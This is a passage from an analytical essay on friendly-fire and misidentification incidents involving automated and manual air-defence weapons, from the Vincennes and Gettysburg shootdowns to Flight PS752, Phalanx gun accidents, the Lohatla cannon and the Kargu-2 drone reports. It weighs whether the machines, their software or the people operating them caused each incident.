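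The design nevertheless made the correct data hard to use. Four 42-inch-square screens showed the commanders a flat map of the tracks, with course and speed but no live altitude. Someone had to select a track to read its altitude on a small console display, and compare readings taken at different times to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers left the small display to people he thought better trained to read it and relied on what they told him over busy voice circuits. His air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, according to General George Crist, head of US Central Command, but passed on the reports of a descent without checking.

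*Machine Failing* counts this as a software failure. On a narrow definition, software fails when it does not meet its written requirements, and Aegis met them. On the article's broader definition, software also fails if it meets its requirements but not its users' needs. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing how fast a track was gaining or losing height, and recalls screaming at his boss about it. By his account, the Navy reviewed the software specification in one meeting of a few hours. Later tests did not make up for this, since Congress's auditors found that the crews could work out roughly where a test threat would come from and when.

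Jaffe's indicator would have contradicted the shouted reports, but it would not have removed the F-14 label. Its value depends on how much the altitude mattered to Rogers, and his superiors disagreed about that. Crowe thought the reports probably did not determine Rogers's decision, since they began only 20 to 30 seconds before he made it. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crist's view fits Rogers's behaviour better, because Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and held off when the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft, so he was evidently still open to new evidence.

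The inquiry's recommendations also undermine the idea that only people failed. Aegis worked as specified, but the specification was poor. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted a plain "ascending" or "descending" label. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, and announced that nobody would be disciplined.

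Better displays might still not have saved the airliner, because much of the other evidence against it was true. It came from an airfield that fighters used, headed for the ship, and did not answer warnings, all of which an airliner could easily do. *Vincennes* sent some of the warnings on a military frequency and the others on the civil distress frequency. The pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the civil one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

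American crews had learned from experience to expect military aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, their ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews therefore had almost no practice with an airliner that seemed threatening enough to challenge, although at least 1,775 commercial flights crossed the area covered by one control centre in a single week that July.

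The crew's account might have gone unchallenged without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first described the aircraft as diving and outside its usual corridor. The inquiry contradicted both claims. The Patriot unit that shot down an F/A-18 in 2003 had no working recorder, so nobody could check its crew's account the same way.

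### *Gettysburg*, December 2024

*Gettysburg* was the air-defence ship for a group led by the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea, fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), *Gettysburg* fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was coming in to land on the carrier. About a minute later it fired at a second F/A-18.

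TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025. The ship misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members saw the ship's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. A second missile, fired at another jet, passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it and fell into the sea. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

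The problems had begun hours earlier. At about 5 p.m., aircraft left to strike Yemen. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times, *Gettysburg* lost Link 16, the network over which American ships and aircraft share positions and identities. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to shoot down incoming drones and missiles. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors about it. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the jets returned, and people on the cruiser came to think that every friendly aircraft had landed.

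The Link 16 outage alone cannot explain the shooting, because the network had come back more than two hours earlier. But it had been unreliable for weeks, and the investigation also found a fault in the messages aircraft use to report their positions. IFF, which should have provided a second check, was also failing. Some of its data were stale, some encrypted replies did not appear on the displays, and some replies did not match up with the tracks ships build from their pooled radar data. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

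Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. *Gettysburg* had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shooting. The early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

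That belief affected how strongly "unknown" suggested a missile. Suppose, with invented figures, that one approaching track in ten is an enemy missile, and that missiles never answer an IFF query. The odds of a missile are then 1 to 9 before the ship sends its query. If IFF misses only one friendly aircraft in 100, silence multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100, and the probability of a missile rises to 100 ÷ 109, or about 92%. If IFF misses half of all friendly aircraft, silence only doubles the odds, and the probability is 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a crew that does not know about the fault will be far too confident that it is looking at a missile.

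### Five minutes without an order

People outside the cruiser could have intervened. According to Air Force Times, the strike group's staff got their first sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m., when their lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what they had taken for a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer running the staff's watch gave no order to cease fire or break off. Most of that delay made no difference to the first two jets, because *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute. An immediate order might have stopped the second shot, and the delay left the third jet exposed.

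The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their judgement that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

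The group had little time to learn to work together. *Gettysburg* operated with the other ships for only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. The ships' joint exercise lasted only two days, and one member of the group complained that there had been no time to find out what did not work and try something else. *Gettysburg* had not helped plan the strikes that the jets were returning from.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, attributes the misidentification to a lack of integrated training, forceful backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention the equipment. But a senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem had appeared "across the board", not just on cruisers, and another said more than $55 million had been spent on Aegis corrections since the incident. A fault shared by many ships could have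 caused a common-mode failure, but of the more than 30 American warships that had taken part in the fighting, *Gettysburg* is the only one the Navy has said shot down a friendly aircraft in this way. So the software fault alone was probably not enough to cause a shootdown.

### What went wrong in each case

| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine got wrong | Nothing about the airliner's height, speed or Mode 3 code, though a separate display showed another aircraft's IFF reply | IFF replies did not match up with tracks, and friendly jets appeared as unknown |
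| What had degraded | Voice circuits | Link 16, IFF, the ship's radar coverage and the early-warning aircraft's radar |
| What people assumed | An F-14 was attacking | All friendly aircraft had landed, and IFF and Link 16 were working |

The first diagnostic question is whether the system did what its designers built it to do. Aegis did on *Vincennes*, but partly failed to on *Gettysburg*. Correct information at the moment of decision would probably have prevented both shootdowns. The computers on *Vincennes* had correct data, but people replaced it with false reports. On *Gettysburg*, people guessed what the aircraft was because the equipment had not identified it.

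Neither system resisted its crew. Rogers fired by turning a key, and the Navy's investigators treat the *Gettysburg* shots as the captain's decision. If anything, the safeguards on *Vincennes* slowed the attack. An operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times without effect, because the officer who had to authorise it kept getting the sequence wrong. The closest the 1988 system came to representing its operators was tracking which console could authorise which step. It had no model of what they believed or wanted.

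The *Vincennes* shootdown was an integration failure. The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14, so that mistake does not show that the software was brittle. The *Gettysburg* shootdown combined an integration failure with a plain software fault. The fault could appear in routine operations, since distinguishing returning friendly jets from enemy missiles is a basic task for an air-defence ship.

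By 2024 ships had a newer data network and newer forms of IFF, but an aircraft that was not identified as friendly could still be treated as an enemy. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, while the 2025 investigation faulted *Gettysburg*'s captain for not making better use of the information available to him. The Navy relieved the *Gettysburg* captain in January 2025, though The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not disclosed any punishments.

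The changes that Fogarty and Crowe recommended would have been little help to *Gettysburg*. In 1988, a label showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have warned Rogers that the reports he was hearing were false. In 2024, the same label could have made the error more convincing, because a fighter landing on a carrier descends towards the ships.

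## The same mistakes with less automation: Flight PS752 and three F-15Es over Kuwait

The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* made the final decision to fire, but they were using one of the most automated combat systems afloat. Two other shootdowns involved simpler equipment, a short-range Iranian missile launcher in 2020 and probably a Kuwaiti fighter in 2026, so they offer a rough comparison. If people attack the wrong aircraft even when they choose the target and fire the weapon themselves, automation cannot be the whole cause of such mistakes.

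### A launcher with the wrong north

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops, in retaliation for a drone strike that had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the Americans to hit back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved mobile missile launchers to positions around Tehran, but it kept the city's international airport open. At 6:12 a.m. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737, took off from there, and one of the launchers fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

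The fullest account from outside Iran is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team of officials who had access to classified intelligence. The launcher was a Russian-made SA-15, also called the Tor-M1, a vehicle with two radars and a crew of three or four. Its software selects which radar returns appear on the screen as targets. The SA-15 cannot easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile on its own, so armies usually link it to a command centre that has more information about the air traffic.

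A launcher also has to know which way is north, or it will show every target in the wrong direction. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), an interim report, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it. This added 107 degrees to every bearing, a figure that Iran's final report in 2021 changed to 105. Bearings run clockwise from north, so for the airliner

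displayed bearing = true bearing + error = 143° + 107° = 250°

The airliner was to the south-east, where the airport was, and flying north-west. The screen showed it to the west-south-west and flying north-east, towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq, where the American bases were.

The error rotated the launcher's picture but did not affect distance, speed or height, which do not depend on where north is. The launcher should therefore still have measured an object climbing at an airliner's speed. However, the Canadian team could not establish how precisely this launcher displayed height or whether the operator looked at it.

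The sequence below follows Iran's final report. The third column counts from the moment the operator detected the airliner.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | The operator reports the target to a coordination centre, which does not receive the message | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | 43 |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner | 60 |
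| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile | 73 |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground | 267 |

Iran's interim report describes four errors: the failed realignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. It says the airliner would have been safe if any one of them had not happened. The last is the hardest to excuse, since the rules forbade operators to fire if they could not reach the coordination centre. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the force responsible, said the soldier took the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The timeline gives 43 seconds from detection to launch, 20 of them after the attempted message. The operator fired again 30 seconds later because the target was still flying.

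### What Iran has not explained

The Government of Canada accepts much of this. Its team thought the misalignment and the misidentification likely, found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack. It did not accept Iran's explanation of how the errors happened.

Iran says the misalignment dates from 4:54 a.m., when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres, but launchers of this kind do not normally need realigning after such a short drive. The error could instead date from about midnight, when the launcher first arrived, if a trailer had carried it there with its power off. The team could not confirm this.

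Iran also says the launcher was then on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. The Canadian team found that hard to believe on a night when, in Hajizadeh's words, "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire", and considered it likely that the launcher was operating throughout. If the radar was off, PS752 was the first departing airliner that the crew could have seen after the move. If it was on, they could also have seen four earlier departures on similar paths, all of which would have seemed to come from the wrong direction. In that case, the misalignment alone would not explain why the operator fired at the fifth. Somebody must have cleared the earlier flights or let them pass, and so had a chance to notice that the launcher's picture was wrong.

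The failed call to the coordination centre is equally uncertain. The team could not confirm that the operator ever attempted it. It found no evidence of jamming or a cyber-attack and thought an overloaded network more likely. But an overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did.

Little is known about what else the operator did to check the target. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF sets may use a different radio band from civil transponders, and Iran has not disclosed whether this launcher had a working set. Some SA-15s carry a television camera, which might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Iran's report does not mention what the rest of the crew were doing. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an SA-15 instructor. If so, inexperience would be a poor explanation.

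Canada's air accident investigators had limited access to the Iranian inquiry and came to a similar view. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Kathy Fox and Van Themsche (2021) called the Iranian account plausible but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. They also rejected the Iranian investigators' position that military actions were outside the scope of an air-safety inquiry. Because of that position, the inquiry identified the missiles as the cause but explained almost nothing about why a soldier launched them.

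The final report blames an "unanticipated error" in identifying threats, even though it also describes a military risk assessment that considered whether the defences might mistake an airliner for an enemy. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021), an entry on an aviation-incident website, quotes the relevant passages. The military rated the risk as low for flights leaving this airport. Its one safeguard for them was to approve each flight before the engines started, and it approved PS752 about 17 minutes before take-off. Somebody in the military therefore knew that a Ukrainian airliner was about to depart. It is still not public whether anyone told the launcher's crew.

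By the four diagnostic questions, this was an integration failure. As far as the evidence shows, the launcher worked as designed but had the wrong heading, and the right one would probably have saved the airliner. Nothing suggests that the launcher resisted its crew or had any model of them. Canadian experts thought the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance. The operator misidentified the airliner, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when they believed an airliner was diving at them while their computers recorded a climb.

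### Three jets in one morning

The Kuwait case is much less well documented. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, in what it called Operation Epic Fury. Three American F-15Es taking part went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

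Many people took "air defenses" to mean ground-based missiles. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days later, reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible and linked the losses to the dispute over fully automated weapons. It also called this explanation puzzling, because the Patriots in the Gulf were there mainly to stop ballistic missiles, which look quite different from an F-15 on radar.

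By then the Wall Street Journal had reported another explanation. Three people familiar with the first accounts said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible*, could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage. A video showed one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and both tail fins gone, and larger ground-launched missiles usually do worse damage. Rogoway thought that six people surviving three shootdowns also suggested small missiles fired from behind. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American crews may have had no warning. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar report from unnamed sources, though these may have been the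 same people.

The two versions could both be true, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. But according to Air Data News, neither Central Command nor Kuwait's defence ministry had confirmed which weapon was involved.

A third account came from Iran. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, describes an interview that Iranian state television broadcast on 17 June with three masked men who said they had used two old F-5 fighters to bomb Camp Buehring, an American base in northern Kuwait. They said they had flown below 50 feet in radio silence, and that the raid confused Kuwaiti forces so much that one of the Kuwaiti fighters shot down the F-15s. Their account, if true, would help explain the mistake, because a pilot who knows that Iranian fighters are nearby has more reason to suspect a jet than one who is hunting slow drones. Central Command's statement also mentions Iranian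 aircraft.

There are good reasons to be careful with this account, though. The men had an interest in taking credit, they could not have known what a Kuwaiti pilot was thinking, and the single-fighter story had been in the news for three months. They also placed their raid on the second day of the war, which would normally mean 1 March, but the F-15s went down on the morning of 2 March in Kuwait. Binnie still described the claim about a single F/A-18 as uncorroborated.

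Neither government appears to have published an inquiry since. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire, but that doesn't explain how the mistake happened. The public record doesn't show whether the F-15Es' IFF was working, whether the Kuwaiti pilot, if a Kuwaiti pilot fired, saw them by eye or only on radar, or whether a controller on the ground had called them hostile. So the first two diagnostic questions have no answer yet.

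### What the comparison supports

PS752 is the stronger evidence here because its main facts come from Iran, which admitted to the shootdown after three days of denial, and from a second government that had every reason to look for something worse. The Kuwait case belongs in the comparison only if the anonymous sources are right. If a Patriot in automatic mode turns out to have fired, the case will be evidence about automation instead.

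PS752 alone shows that a person can mistake an airliner for a missile, and fire at it twice, without the weapon making the decision. Fighter pilots have long made similar errors. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject after what Central Command, quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". That phrase doesn't specify how the other aircraft selected its target.

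None of this means that automation is harmless. Non-smokers get lung cancer, which proves that smoking is not its only cause but says nothing about how much smoking raises the risk. For that, one needs rates:

error rate = friendly or civil aircraft attacked ÷ friendly or civil aircraft encountered

Suppose human operators attack two friendly aircraft in 10,000 encounters and automatic weapons attack two in 1,000. The automatic weapons are ten times as dangerous per encounter, but a list of accidents would show two for each. The list would be the same if the encounter numbers were swapped and the human operators were ten times as dangerous. The calculation for Patriot in 2003 was possible because the number of coalition flights was known. There is no such number for Iranian launchers or Kuwaiti fighters.

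The flight counts in the Canadian report overstate how often air defence crews shoot down airliners by mistake. Before PS752 took off, 21 flights had landed at the airport that morning and nine had left, so the defences shot down one flight in 31. But we only have such a detailed count because of the shootdown. Nobody has published the same count for all the nights on which an SA-15 crew near an airport did nothing wrong, and including them would make the rate far lower.

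Some of the evidence for human control is also missing from the record, because when a person looks at a bad track and decides not to fire, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry. If the launcher outside Tehran was operating all morning, somebody may have held fire on four airliners before PS752. We know about the Patriot officers who held their fire in 2003 only because another battery fired. But a person's ability to stop after a first mistake did not help in Tehran, where the operator had half a minute between missiles, or in Kuwait, if one pilot did fire three times.

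It is also unclear whether more automation would have saved PS752. Software that classified targets only by speed and climb would not have been affected by the launcher's misalignment with north, and might have recognised an airliner. But Patriot's software misclassified the British Tornado as a missile because of its flight profile. A data link that carried the flight's identity to the launcher would have been a safer improvement, whether a person or a computer decided to fire.

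## Automatic guns that hit their own side: Phalanx and the Lohatla accident

A soldier chose the target outside Tehran, but some guns can open fire without a person choosing one, and their accidents look much more like a machine going rogue. Between 1989 and 1996, Phalanx naval guns killed an American officer, hit an American battleship and shot down an American aircraft. In 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa. That gun was in manual mode, and investigators blamed a broken mechanical part, though news outlets called it a robot in their headlines.

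### How Phalanx selects a target

The Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* describes Phalanx as a radar-controlled Gatling gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within roughly a mile. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in a little over five seconds, which is too little time for a person to study the target. The gun can fire about 270 rounds in that time.

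The gun therefore runs the whole sequence by itself. A search radar scans around the ship, and the computer works out the distance, speed and course of each object the radar detects. An object counts as a target if it is coming closer, could hit the ship on its present course, and is flying within preset speed limits. A second radar then tracks the target and, in automatic mode, the gun fires. This radar also tracks the gun's bullets, so the computer can measure how far they miss and correct the aim. Naval Gazing (2021), a blog about warships, cites an estimate that this technique, closed-loop spotting, makes the gun about ten times as lethal.

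None of these criteria distinguishes friend from foe. Phalanx does not rely on IFF, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can meet them as easily as a missile can.

Crews knew this. Two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, killing 37 sailors, and its Phalanx never fired. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain said the gun was normally in manual mode, in which it tracks targets but does not shoot, because in automatic mode it might attack harmless low-flying aircraft. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources thought automatic mode would have worked that day, but investigators were still checking whether the gun was fully functional.

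In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that automation has reduced operators from active control to passive supervision, a view similar to Hawley's of Patriot crews. This fairly describes the seconds in which a Phalanx fires, but people still decide when to switch it to automatic and what else is nearby when they do.

### Three accidents at sea

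On 11 October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* was in a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from its Phalanx struck USS *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator and injuring another sailor. Some later accounts give the date as 10 October, but news reports that week put the accident on Wednesday, which was the 11th.

The cause is less well documented than the casualties. The usual explanation is that the gun hit its target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. If so, the gun followed its rules, because a falling drone can still be a fast object heading towards the ship, and the rules took no account of what was behind the target.

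The next accident came on 25 February 1991, the same day the Scud hit the barracks at Dhahran. The battleship USS *Missouri* was shelling the Kuwaiti coast when Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at it. According to *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* (Cox, 2021), one fell short and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the other after it passed *Missouri*. That day *Missouri* also launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that confuse missiles. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired a burst at the chaff. *Missouri*'s former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

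Accounts differ on when this happened. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during the Silkworm attack. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it during a false alarm that afternoon, after *Gloucester* had left. In that version, another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, reported a likely missile after Iraqi troops blew up an oil well and smoke rose from the shore. *Missouri* launched chaff, which fell between the battleship and *Jarrett*, whose gun locked on to it. The afternoon version is more convincing because it separates two alarms that a witness could easily have merged years later.

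It is unclear whether *Jarrett*'s gun followed its rules. The Pentagon document, which is about exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, says the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. Once chaff has spread out, it drifts at about the speed of the wind, so a gun that selects targets by speed should not target it, which favours a malfunction. But chaff leaves its launcher quickly, and the radar may have detected it before it slowed down.

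The same document lists 21 American tanks and fighting vehicles that American depleted-uranium rounds hit during the ground war. Most of the rounds came from tanks whose crews had chosen the target themselves. The one automatic gun on the list caused no casualties, but tanks also fired at far more targets.

The third accident happened on 4 June 1996 (3 June in Hawaii), when the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that both crew members survived without serious injury. A Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996), and the ships stopped using live ammunition until the investigation ended.

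The distances suggest a simpler explanation. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, an entry based on unofficial sources, says the aircraft was flying at 340 knots, about 175 metres per second, with the target at least 5,500 metres behind it. Suppose that the gun's range was one mile, or about 1,600 metres, and that the aircraft flew straight over the ship. Then

time the aircraft spends in range = 2 × 1,600 m ÷ 175 m/s ≈ 18 s

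delay before the target comes into range = 5,500 m ÷ 175 m/s ≈ 31 s

On these figures, the crew had about 13 seconds to enable the gun safely, after the aircraft had left its range and before the target entered it. If they enabled it earlier, the aircraft would be the only object in range, and it was low, fast and coming closer. Later accounts say investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire too soon, which would mean the gun worked according to its rules.

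On the diagnostic, the *El Paso* and *Yugiri* accidents look like brittle failures. The radar measurements were probably accurate, and more precise ones would not have helped, because the gun's criteria did not include who was in the aircraft or what was behind the drone. The people who enabled the guns had that information or could have had it, so the accidents were also partly integration failures. There is no sign in any of the three cases that the gun resisted an order to stop, and Phalanx's criteria describe incoming objects, not its crew.

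### Lohatla, 12 October 2007

The gun at Lohatla was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, a Swiss design that crews can aim by hand or through a computer. South Africa's defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets on the battery's first day with live ammunition. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrels in position.

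The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left to point along the line of guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shells. The shells killed nine soldiers and injured 15. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) adds that all the victims were hit from the right. Because the crews were lined up in the path of fire, even a very short burst could hit 24 people.

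The first reports instead described a computerised gun out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) said a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Headlines abroad included Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) and The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007). Time wrote of "robotic cannons" that could acquire their own targets.

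The minister's figures also need correcting. Each barrel of this type of gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or 9.2 a second, so 15 to 20 rounds would take roughly 1.6 to 2.2 seconds. Lekota said in his written statement that the burst took less than a second, and the Mail & Guardian reported him as saying one-eighth of a second. Scharre argues that the damage an automated system can do depends partly on how long a failure continues before a person corrects it. Even if the burst at Lohatla lasted two seconds, it was probably over before anyone could have understood what was happening, which left almost no chance to intervene.

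### The software theory and the broken link

Much of the case for a software fault came from Richard Young, an engineer and the head of a defence company. He told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during trials in the mid-1990s. He said the testers had tied a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun swinging, and it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control, and that South Africa, then under an arms embargo, had automated the guns without the company's help.

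This is a good reason to distrust the computerised mode, but the guns at Lohatla were in manual mode. Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the military publisher Jane's, doubted the software theory within a week. He suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning, and said this was "not a robot gone out of control".

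The military board of inquiry agreed that the cause was mechanical but found a different fault. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports its findings, which the minister announced on 25 January 2008. A connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained the maintenance needed. Ten of the army's 48 guns had sheared pins. The board recommended a redesign, new acceptance tests, and inspection and maintenance before crews trained with the guns again. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a police investigation also ruled out software and negligence.

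Ten faulty guns out of 48 is a high proportion. If they were distributed at random, the chance that a line of eight would include at least one is

1 − (38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 × … × 31/41) ≈ 87%

Yet two days earlier another battery had completed the same exercise safely, firing at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns. Unless most of the pins sheared after that, a sheared pin alone is probably not enough to cause an accident like this, and something else must normally keep the gun from swinging round.

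Most of the remaining dispute is about those other safeguards. Young told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, which should have stopped it from turning too far and cut its power, were apparently not in place, and he considered this negligence. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked about static safety pins that should have limited the gun's field of fire. The minister's account raises a similar question. Clamped barrels should not have been able to swing, so either the clamp failed or nobody refastened it after the repair.

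The board's full report might answer this, but the government did not release it with the findings. *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (Mail & Guardian, 2008) reports that the minister's spokesman had already called full publication unlikely. Groenewald was still demanding it under a later minister. The mechanical finding is still credible because investigators identified a specific broken part and found similar damage in other guns. The finding that nobody was negligent is much weaker without a public explanation of the clamps and end-stops.

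On the diagnostic, this was a mechanical fault, and probably also an integration failure if the other safeguards were missing. The gun did not do what its designers had built it to do. No sensor or software was choosing its target, so better input would not have helped, and the gun did not misidentify the soldiers. A broken gearbox connection cannot represent a crew or have a goal to defend against correction.

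### The SWORDS rumour

In April 2008 a rumour spread that SWORDS, an American ground robot, had aimed its gun at its own troops in Iraq. SWORDS was a bomb-disposal robot with a gun added, and a soldier controlled it by radio. Lemonodor's *SWORDS* (2007), a blog post from the previous summer, reports that three had gone to Iraq after a delay over safety. The original robots sometimes spun out of control and could miss an operator's commands when the signal was weak, so engineers modified them before deployment.

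The rumour came from a remark by Kevin Fahey, an Army official, that the gun had moved when nobody intended it to. He did not say it had fired or hurt anyone. According to Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, the manufacturer and the Pentagon both denied that the robot had dangerously malfunctioned. The manufacturer acknowledged three uncommanded movements but said all three happened in testing before the robots went to Iraq, from causes including a loose wire and a broken solder joint. These explanations came from people with an interest in defending the robot, but they are much more plausible than a deliberate attack, because SWORDS had no software for choosing whom to shoot.

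## Drones said to have hunted people on their own: Libya in 2020 and Chasiv Yar in 2024

Unlike SWORDS, the drones in two better-known stories supposedly chose their own targets. In 2021, news outlets reported that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, might have hunted soldiers in Libya without human control. In June 2026, a Ukrainian drone maker said that ten drones in a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar two years earlier. The evidence for both stories is weak. If the stories are true, the drones did what people had sent them to do, so neither attack was a machine failure.

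### What the UN panel wrote

In the spring of 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, which the UN recognised and Turkey armed, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), a group of independent investigators, covered the offensive in a 548-page report on breaches of the arms embargo. The report made the news for two sentences about the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes.

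In the first sentence, the panel lists the weapons that "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers: large unmanned aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with "other loitering munitions". Crews on the ground fly the large aircraft, and because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if those crews had carried out nearly all the attacks. "Remotely" probably means from a distance, since the panel also wrote of "remote air attacks" in the next paragraph.

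The panel's categories are also loose. One of its tables lists the Kargu-2 simply as a "loitering munition". The same table includes the Israeli Harpy, a 1980s design that circles for hours and dives on radars. If the panel counted the Harpy as a lethal autonomous weapon, such weapons were decades old by 2020.

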